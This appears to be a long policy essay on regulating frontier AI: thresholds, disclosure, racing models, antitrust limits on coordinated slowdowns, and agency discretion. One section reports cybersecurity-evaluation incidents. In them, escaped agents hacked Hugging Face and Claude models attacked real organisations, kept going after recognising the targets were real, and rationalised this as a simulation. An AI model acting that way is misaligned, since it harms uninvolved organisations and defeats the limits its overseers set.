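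A company threshold works less well for developers who do not need a large budget. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that AI progress no longer depends mainly on scaling up initial training, which only large companies could afford. If that is right, a small company might take an open-weight model, train it further for hacking and still spend far less than $1 billion. A spending threshold also applies to only a handful of known companies, so it does badly on Hayek's test of generality. It suits duties about how a company behaves, such as guarding its secrets or protecting whistleblowers, but a law also needs some test for dangerous models from developers below the threshold.

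### Do developers keep to their published policies?

Disclosure is useful only if what developers publish is specific and true. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. A low score reflects a lack of adequate public evidence and doesn't show that a company broke its promises. Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and some of the 16 hardly develop models.

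The safety policies are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It finds that it is hard to predict what a company would do under its policy, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

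A dispute in February 2026 showed why the wording of a developer's safety policy matters. OpenAI's policy called for extra safeguards on models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, a category in which it placed its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken California's law, which requires developers to follow their own policies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the policy's wording ambiguous. The company said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Disclosure allowed an outsider to make the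 accusation, but a company that writes its own policy can also benefit from ambiguity in it.

Developers can also change their policies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with some public explanation, but for 64% of the material changes in those eight, a reader could not learn from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of commitment counts as identifying the change. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels, but it had dropped a reference to research moving at twice its 2020–2024 rate from one of its thresholds, leaving only "historical rates".

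Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If we count the 173 new commitments as improvements, slightly less than half of all changes were for the worse. More troubling, the explanations left out 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. These figures are rough because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which would take them very little work.

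Even a stable and specific policy doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR unpublished material. But such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised outside audits of whether developers follow their policies.

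### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The San Francisco lawsuit cites this attack. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but an outside testing company had mistakenly left the connection open.

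In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They would probably not have found out if Anthropic had stayed silent.

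Anthropic's first account, from July, was incomplete because its search had missed a set of test runs containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading on 9 September. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. An insurer relying on the July account would have underestimated the problem, and could not have corrected the error without Anthropic's records.

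These disclosures still led to changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and new rules for outside testers. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to its staff and records. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen a law it had lobbied against the year before, although an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back its competitors. Most of this happened without an official telling any developer what to do, as supporters of disclosure would hope.

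But the legal duty to report incidents did not produce any of it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a California official told a legislative hearing the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It added that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may need a full investigation to establish all that, even though reports are meant to prompt such investigations.

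Because the disclosures were voluntary, the companies also chose their limits. OpenAI let outside researchers examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities well before then. The researchers agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report serious failures even when nobody is hurt, and would give officials power to investigate. Because a company that never looks for incidents will have none to report, they also want minimum standards for risk assessments. They would allow anonymous reporting, which would encourage honesty but prevent customers and insurers from using the reports to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

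### When nobody can act on a report

Disclosure affects Calder only if a reader can stop Calder or make it worse off. Customers can leave, but they may want Heron because it is powerful, and the bank that Heron might attack isn't a customer. Insurers have influence only if Calder needs insurance, and courts only if liability law covers the harm. Calder can satisfy a disclosure law by accurately reporting that Heron could shut down a payment system, then release Heron anyway if its own policy permits. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours federal regulation, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

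Officials who receive reports may also lack the power or expertise to use them. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting to a state agency with limited authority brings most of the burden of disclosure and little of the benefit. Some state laws also restrict the agency from sharing what it learns about models that companies use internally, although those reports may matter most to national security. The simplest improvement is to let the agency share them confidentially with people who can act on them. Whether anyone should have the power to stop Heron is a separate question, but disclosure can't replace that power if the harm would be too large to compensate for and happen too fast for a legislature to prevent.

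### Who changes the threshold?

Thresholds go out of date and need updating. The Institute for Law & AI article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and giving agencies the power to change it quickly. Its example of a quick change comes from export controls on AI chips. After the US government restricted sales to China in 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to stay just within the limits. In October 2023, the Commerce Department issued a new rule covering the modified chips and put it into effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she would control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day".

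This closed the gap but moved the policy towards outcome-steering. Although the new rule was general in form, officials wrote it after looking at particular products from a known company. An AI regulator with the same power could wait until Calder had trained Egret at 3.6 × 10^25 operations and then lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25, and Calder would have little protection even though the rule named nobody.

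The EU lets the Commission amend its thresholds itself, by delegated act. California's agency can only reassess the definitions each year and advise the legislature. California's approach gives officials less discretion but will probably be slower. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how American agencies have less room to interpret vague statutes than they once did. A legislature that wants quick updates should therefore explicitly grant the power to make them.

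A law can let an official update thresholds while limiting the official's discretion. It could apply each new threshold only to training that starts after the change, require the official to publish reasons, and let a court check those reasons against a stated purpose. It could also replace the official's judgment with a formula, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. But a formula can change only the number at which the threshold is set. If training compute no longer indicates which models are dangerous, somebody has to choose a different measure, and that choice will require judgment about the models and companies that the new rule will cover.

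## Competition rules and the pressure to race

Liability and disclosure both work better if customers can leave a careless developer for a careful one. This is one reason ordoliberals put competition at the centre of the framework. Competition also saves the state from having to direct anyone. When Calder overcharges for Heron, an official has to step in only if customers have nowhere else to go. A company with strong rivals also has less power over a government considering a rule the company dislikes.

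Böhm compared the kind of competition the founders had in mind to a race, in which everyone runs in the same direction, and contrasted it with a fight, in which people win by hurting each other. Eucken's student Leonhard Miksch added that companies must not compete at the expense of suppliers, creditors, workers or taxpayers. Critics of competition in AI also call it a race, but they think the competitors get ahead by putting everyone else at risk.

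### Concentration from chips to chatbots

A frontier developer depends on several concentrated markets. Nvidia designs most of the chips developers use for training, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, which rent out computing power. Epoch AI's list of the model developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 has five names.

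The same companies also operate at several levels. Google designs chips, runs a cloud service and develops models. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A newcomer may therefore have to rent computing power from a company that profits when one of its rivals does well.

The market for models is more open than the markets it depends on. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so customers who don't need the newest model have plenty of choice.

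Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share, in percent, and adding up the results. A market split equally among five developers would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines called any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. If two developers merged, the score would rise to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Real shares are harder to establish, because a developer with a fifth of the computing capacity may have much more or less than a fifth of the sales.

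Ordoliberals also worry about power over opinion. Küsters (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that a chatbot's owner can combine market dominance with detailed knowledge of each user and the ability to decide which answers are acceptable. One of his examples is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When someone ran it on a laptop, it gave a nuanced answer about whether Taiwan is a nation state, but in DeepSeek's own app, the company's filters made the answer vaguer. This seems a good argument for many suppliers, since a user who distrusts one set of filters can try another.

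### Tools against concentration

Merger control lets an authority block a takeover that would weaken competition, but AI companies can gain influence without a takeover. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a merger and cleared it. In 2025, however, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review.

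Exceptions can also weaken competition rules. German law lets the economics minister approve a merger that the cartel office has blocked, if the benefits to the whole economy are large enough. Hans Otto Lenel, once Eucken's assistant, objected in the 1970s that such benefits were too vague to support a rule. "Safety" and "winning the race with China" would be equally vague grounds for letting two AI developers merge.

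Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers. From January 2027, for example, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to move their data to a competitor. A similar rule for AI might let a hospital move its agents' stored instructions and history from Heron to another model.

Conduct rules apply to companies that an authority has designated as especially powerful. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, a company normally qualifies as a "gatekeeper" if it runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either has yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or is worth at least €75 billion. For instance, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of competitors. The act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not list AI models as a separate category. In November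 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be covered.

Britain's law leaves more to its competition authority, the CMA, which investigates a company, designates it and then writes requirements for that company alone. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, including the AI summaries above the search results, but left out the Gemini assistant for now. The EU's single list of duties is closer to a general rule, whereas the CMA has much of the discretion that Eucken gave his monopoly office. Tailored rules may suit a fast-changing market better, but they also let each designated company try to negotiate its own requirements.

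### The model of a race

All these tools aim to increase the number of independent competitors or to help the smaller ones. But if safety work slows a developer down, and other people bear most of the harm from skipping it, more competitors could make everyone less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Calder gains by releasing Heron early whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone wait.

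*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

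A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

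s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. A higher µ leads to more safety, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

The calculation changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second. A leader with a large lead can afford to be careful, while one with a rival close behind cuts corners. With µ = 3 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

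| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams and more knowledge both increase the danger here, but not in every case. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (high µ), extra teams help, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. At µ = 10, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. When enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

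Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk considerably. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and µ at 3, five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, would choose complete safety instead of running a 40% risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams. They also recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is the opposite of Eucken's advice.

### How well the model fits 2026

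The assumption that capabilities are public fits AI development fairly well. Developers publish test results at every launch, and independent groups rank their models within days. Disclosure duties make more of this information public, which may increase the pressure to race while helping customers and insurers. But developers can still hide what their unreleased models can do.

The assumption of a single prize fits AI development less well. Several developers sell models of similar ability, and the lead changes often. A developer in second place loses sales but rarely goes out of business. This could change if one developer automates AI research first and pulls far ahead, which many people in the industry expect or fear.

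The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster looks wrong. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models both broke into real companies' systems, though neither developer had won the race. If five developers each had an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year would be 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Adding developers can therefore increase the danger even if none of them is racing.

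The model also overstates how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. Customers want agents that follow instructions, so some safety work also helps sales. Precautions against rare catastrophes help sales less, since customers may never notice them.

On balance, the worry about racing is still reasonable despite these criticisms, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ or e. An argument for merging companies that relied on those values would be very weak.

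### Correcting the harm and keeping competition

An ordoliberal can reply that the trouble comes from the harm to strangers and that the law should correct it directly. Liability is one way. Suppose we add to the model a rule that the winner pays damages of L if it causes a disaster, measured as a share of what winning is worth. With e = 1 and teams that know nobody's capability, the same reasoning gives:

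s = L/(1 + L) + µ/n

Damages can reduce the risk without changing the number of teams. With five teams and µ = 3, damages worth a quarter of the prize cut the risk from 40% to 20%, and damages worth two-thirds of the prize remove it. But it may be impossible to collect damages from the winner.

A common minimum standard does not depend on anyone's wealth. If the law requires s to be at least 0.9, the five teams in this example will all choose exactly 0.9, and the risk will fall to 10%. Each team still has the same chance of winning, because the rule slows them all equally. Adding a sixth team would not change the result. Miksch wanted roughly this kind of competition, in which companies could not gain by passing risks to others.

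In the model, everyone can see s, but a real regulator has to measure safety with imperfect tests. Developers will compete to pass those tests as cheaply as they can. The standard also binds only developers within the law's reach, so Chinese laboratories could ignore an American standard unless both governments adopted it.

Minimum standards can protect established companies too. A set of tests that costs $50 million takes 0.5% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Secrecy makes this worse, because a small company can hardly prepare for a rule it cannot read, while a large one can often find out about it through its contacts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller laboratories objected in August 2026 to a federal AI rulebook that the government was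 keeping private.

The remedy is to publish the tests, apply them only to models with dangerous capabilities, and perhaps have the government run them at its own expense. Small developers will still be at some disadvantage, but this seems acceptable for a model like Heron, because a small developer's model could do as much damage as a large one's.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. No signatures came from SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both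 endorsed the letter.

The letter says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down if that became necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger of extinction.

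Others wanted the companies to act first. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September called on frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with outside verification. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

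### Agreements to slow down under competition law

Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued these companies in federal court in California, alleging an unlawful agreement that makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking for regulation. Public statements of support are rather weak evidence of an agreement, but the case shows why the developers' lawyers are nervous.

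American law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because it is a promise between competitors to stop developing and selling products.

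In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a contract. Each could instead hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

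Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. A judge might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that loses would owe three times the damages. This uncertainty may already discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, possibly because they feared regulators' attention, according to Lawfare, a legal news site.

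European law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development" unless consumers share in the benefits and a milder restriction could not achieve them. Such agreements can make products worse for the public. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed a modest level of safety and present it as the industry standard.

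Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. AI companies also sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But some senators were sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

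Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. These letters help only if they arrive promptly. They are also a form of outcome-steering, because officials rule on privately negotiated plans one at a time. Published guidance that protects the exchange of test results and incident reports, but not agreements about release dates or prices, would be closer to a general rule.

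### A common pace as a rule or a cartel

Developers who agree among themselves on a pace of development form a cartel in Eucken's sense, even if their motives are good, because they choose the limits and outsiders have no vote. A government waiver does not change this and may make it worse, since the state would then be protecting private limits on output, as German courts did before 1933.

A statute could set the same pace through a general rule. Felstead notes that if the law required every developer to stop at a stated capability until its model passed a published safety test, the competition-law problem would largely disappear, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. They may still lobby for limits that suit them, and critics have accused Amodei of doing so with his later plan for federal legislation. But a legislature has to vote on the limits in public, and newcomers know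 what they must do to enter.

The form of the limit also affects which companies benefit. Suppose Calder is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the law sets a maximum capability, the rival catches up within six months and Calder loses its lead. If the law instead lets every developer improve by the same amount each year, Calder stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Established companies should therefore prefer a limit on the rate of progress, and a legislature that wants to slow AI without protecting them should prefer a maximum capability.

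## Case-by-case decisions on models and companies

Even when a law sets a maximum capability for every model, someone has to check whether a particular model exceeds it. If that person only has to read a test score, the law works as a general rule. Outcome-steering begins when an official has to judge how dangerous Heron is, or what Calder should do about it. The official can step in at six stages, from before Heron's training to the middle of an attack. An official who waits tends to have better evidence but can prevent less of the harm.

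### From permission to train to emergency shutdown

An authority that must approve training has to decide before there is a model to test. It can look at how much computing power Calder plans to use, how well Calder guards its data centres, and what its previous model could do, but a forecast from these facts may be badly wrong. Calder could appeal a licensing agency's decision within the agency and then in court, though a judge could do little with a disputed forecast except check that the agency had followed its procedure. The power to refuse training is still valuable, because nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar early step in its traditional process, which requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

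At the next stage, approval before release, the agency has a finished model, Calder's safety case and the test results. The closest precedent is medicine, where a drug company pays for its own trials but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data itself and often consults a panel of outside experts. A company that the FDA turns down can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Tests on Heron are weaker evidence than drug trials, however. A trial on a few thousand patients is good evidence about the next million because human bodies work in much the same way, but some of Heron's next million users will be looking for ways around its safeguards. The FDA also aims to review a standard application in about ten months, and by then an open-weight model might have caught up with Heron's hacking ability.

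Usually only the applicant can appeal, although the people Heron might harm have as much reason to challenge an approval as Calder has to challenge a refusal. In nuclear licensing, people who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing. An AI law with a similar provision would have to define who is affected enough by a model to request one.

The agency can approve Heron with conditions instead of refusing it. It might limit Heron to vetted customers, require Calder to keep logs, or cap the number of copies that one customer may run. The most useful evidence for choosing conditions is how often outside testers got past the safeguards and how customers used earlier models. Calder could ask a court to strike out a condition unrelated to the danger. But it may prefer to bargain because a lawsuit takes longer, and the conditions then start to look like a private contract with the agency.

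Once Heron is on sale, the agency can order Calder to correct a fault. By then it has incident reports, complaints and its own tests of the finished product. The order can name the fault and a deadline and leave the method to Calder, which might retrain Heron or add a filter. After the repair, the agency has to repeat its tests, because fixing one behaviour can change others. Calder can contest the order in court before complying, if the deadline leaves enough time.

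A recall takes the model off the market, either permanently or until the company fixes it. The agency would usually want evidence that Heron had done harm, or was about to, and that a milder order would not be enough. American federal agencies normally have to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing the licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. A judge can also suspend a recall during an appeal. If a model runs on Calder's own servers, the company can withdraw it within minutes, but hospitals that depend on Heron would lose it just as quickly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the decision before release is effectively final.

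An emergency shutdown is for an attack that is already under way. The official may have an hour to decide and a few logs as evidence. Someone with the authority to give the order has to be on duty, and Calder and its cloud provider need the means to carry it out. Any appeal has to come afterwards. A law could make up for this by having the order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. Hayek accepted acting first and reviewing later in the case of infected wells.

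### When an official might do better than a rule

The case for these powers is strongest where a mistake is permanent. Damages cannot undo a death, and Calder cannot retrieve a model that thieves have copied. When a decision cannot be reversed, it is worth spending money to learn more before making it. Suppose that holding Heron back for three months would cost its customers $300 million, and that there is a 1% chance that testing in those months will reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of harm. The expected benefit of the delay is then $1 billion. A general rule could impose the same three months on every model, but an official could release Heron after three weeks if the tests went well and hold back a more worrying model for a year.

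Frontier models are also few, and they differ from one another. Heron's main danger is hacking, while a competitor's might be biology or a tendency to deceive its testers. A legislature that wrote its rule with Heron in mind could miss both. Even a good rule may become outdated, as happened with compute thresholds that didn't account for reasoning models.

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards offers a way to weigh these points. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that a rule costs 40 to write and 2 each time someone applies it. Discretion costs only 10 to set up but 8 per case, because the company and the agency both have to hire experts and argue. For n cases, the totals are:

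Rule: 40 + 2n

Discretion: 10 + 8n

The two are equal at five cases. Discretion is cheaper below five, and the rule is cheaper above.

Each model release counts as a separate case, so five developers that each release four models a year produce 20 cases a year, which favours a general rule. But if the rule goes out of date after three months, it covers only five releases before someone has to spend another 40 to rewrite it, so it loses its advantage.

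Mistakes can matter more than either cost. Suppose a wrong decision, whether it lets through a dangerous model or blocks a safe one, costs 20 on average:

| How often each is wrong | Cost of the rule | Cost of discretion | Equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is ever wrong | 40 + 2n | 10 + 8n | 5 cases |
| Rule 30%, official 10% | 40 + 8n | 10 + 10n | 15 cases |
| Rule 10%, official 40% | 40 + 4n | 10 + 16n | 2.5 cases |

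If officials judge well because they can examine each model, discretion is cheaper for up to 15 cases. If they judge badly because they are poorly informed or under pressure, the rule is cheaper from the third case on.

When the stakes are catastrophic, accuracy is nearly all that matters. If a wrong decision costs 1,000 instead of 20, an official who is wrong 10% of the time is better than a rule that is wrong 11% of the time, however many cases there are. The official's one-point advantage in accuracy is worth 10 per case, more than the 6 that the rule saves. The small number of frontier developers is therefore a weaker argument for discretion than it first appears, and the size of the possible harm is a stronger one, provided that officials make fewer mistakes than rules. There is hardly any evidence on whether they do so for frontier AI.

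### Starting with principles

Deciding case by case takes less work if the agency publishes its decisions. The next company with a model like Heron can read the first decision and skip most of the argument, and over time the decisions become something like rules. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar move from principles to rules, though they would also let legislators write some requirements as rules from the start.

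Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on seven assumptions, two of which concern developers' incentives and regulators' limited expertise. The other five are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules, and developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may prefer more rules.

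Some of the assumptions fit better than others. Google can cope with uncertainty much more easily than a newcomer with one product and a year's funding. Safety practices are also less new than they were in 2024. Regulators need no more experience to require companies to report incidents within 15 days, so that can already be a rule. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether Heron will attack a bank, so a principle with close supervision makes more sense for that risk.

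The larger risk is that the agency never writes general rules. It has little reason to give up its discretion, and developers that have learned to deal with the agency may not want it to. A legislature could require the agency to propose a rule on any question it has decided a certain number of times, perhaps ten.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build what they would need to regulate well, such as secure channels for reports, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers very little.

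This is good advice under either philosophy, since someone must be able to tell whether Heron passed the test even under a general rule. But quickly updated definitions and thresholds leave officials with discretion, and an agency with skilled staff and flexible powers will face pressure to use them.

### What can go wrong, and what helps

Calder may spend two years and billions of dollars on Heron without knowing whether an official will let it sell the model. Published criteria reduce this uncertainty only if they are about as specific as a list of tests and passing scores.

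Discretion also makes it easier for the agency to favour one company, which is the central point of the ordoliberal argument about privilege. Requiring written reasons partly remedies this. If the agency approves Heron and refuses a rival with the same scores, it has to explain the difference, and the rival can challenge that explanation in court. Written reasons help less when no comparable model exists, as will often be the case for the most advanced model.

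Politicians may pressure the agency too, for example to approve a domestic company's model before an election. Legislatures often try to prevent this by giving officials fixed terms and protection from dismissal. That protection may not hold, as when President Trump dismissed members of several American agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

Officials also have personal reasons to be too cautious. The press will name the official who approved Heron if it causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will know if a refusal leaves hospitals with security flaws that Heron would have found. Deadlines limit the delay, but the law has to specify what happens when one passes. Automatic refusal would make the deadline pointless, and automatic approval would be reckless for a model that can attack payment systems. A reasonable compromise is automatic approval only for models that score below a stated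 level on the tests for dangerous abilities.

None of these remedies gives the agency its own information. A court that reviews a decision on Heron will mostly read material from Calder. To check that material, the agency needs access to the model and people who know where to look, which is the main reason to build expertise before granting the power.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a less obvious problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that makes the best available decision each time can end up with worse results than one that has committed to a rule in advance, because people anticipate its decisions. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, its best choice is to build dams to protect them, so people who expect the dams will build the houses.

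A developer could exploit an agency in the same way. Suppose Heron would cost $2 billion to train, bring benefits of $3 billion and cause expected harm of $1.5 billion. It is not worth building, because the training cost and the harm together exceed the benefits by $500 million. But once Calder has spent the $2 billion, refusing approval will not recover it, and the benefits exceed the harm by $1.5 billion. An official who judges the case on its merits at that point will approve Heron. If Calder foresees this and expects to earn more than $2 billion, it will train Heron whatever the agency has threatened.

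An independent agency that cares about its reputation might refuse anyway. Deciding before training is more reliable, because the $2 billion is still unspent and the official can count it as a cost. Requiring permission to train therefore largely avoids the commitment problem, although the evidence at that stage is the worst of the six. A fixed prohibition also avoids the problem, as long as the legislature does not yield to pressure to change the law.

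The same weakness can hurt developers. A government that has agreed to one set of terms can demand better ones once the company depends on the arrangement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

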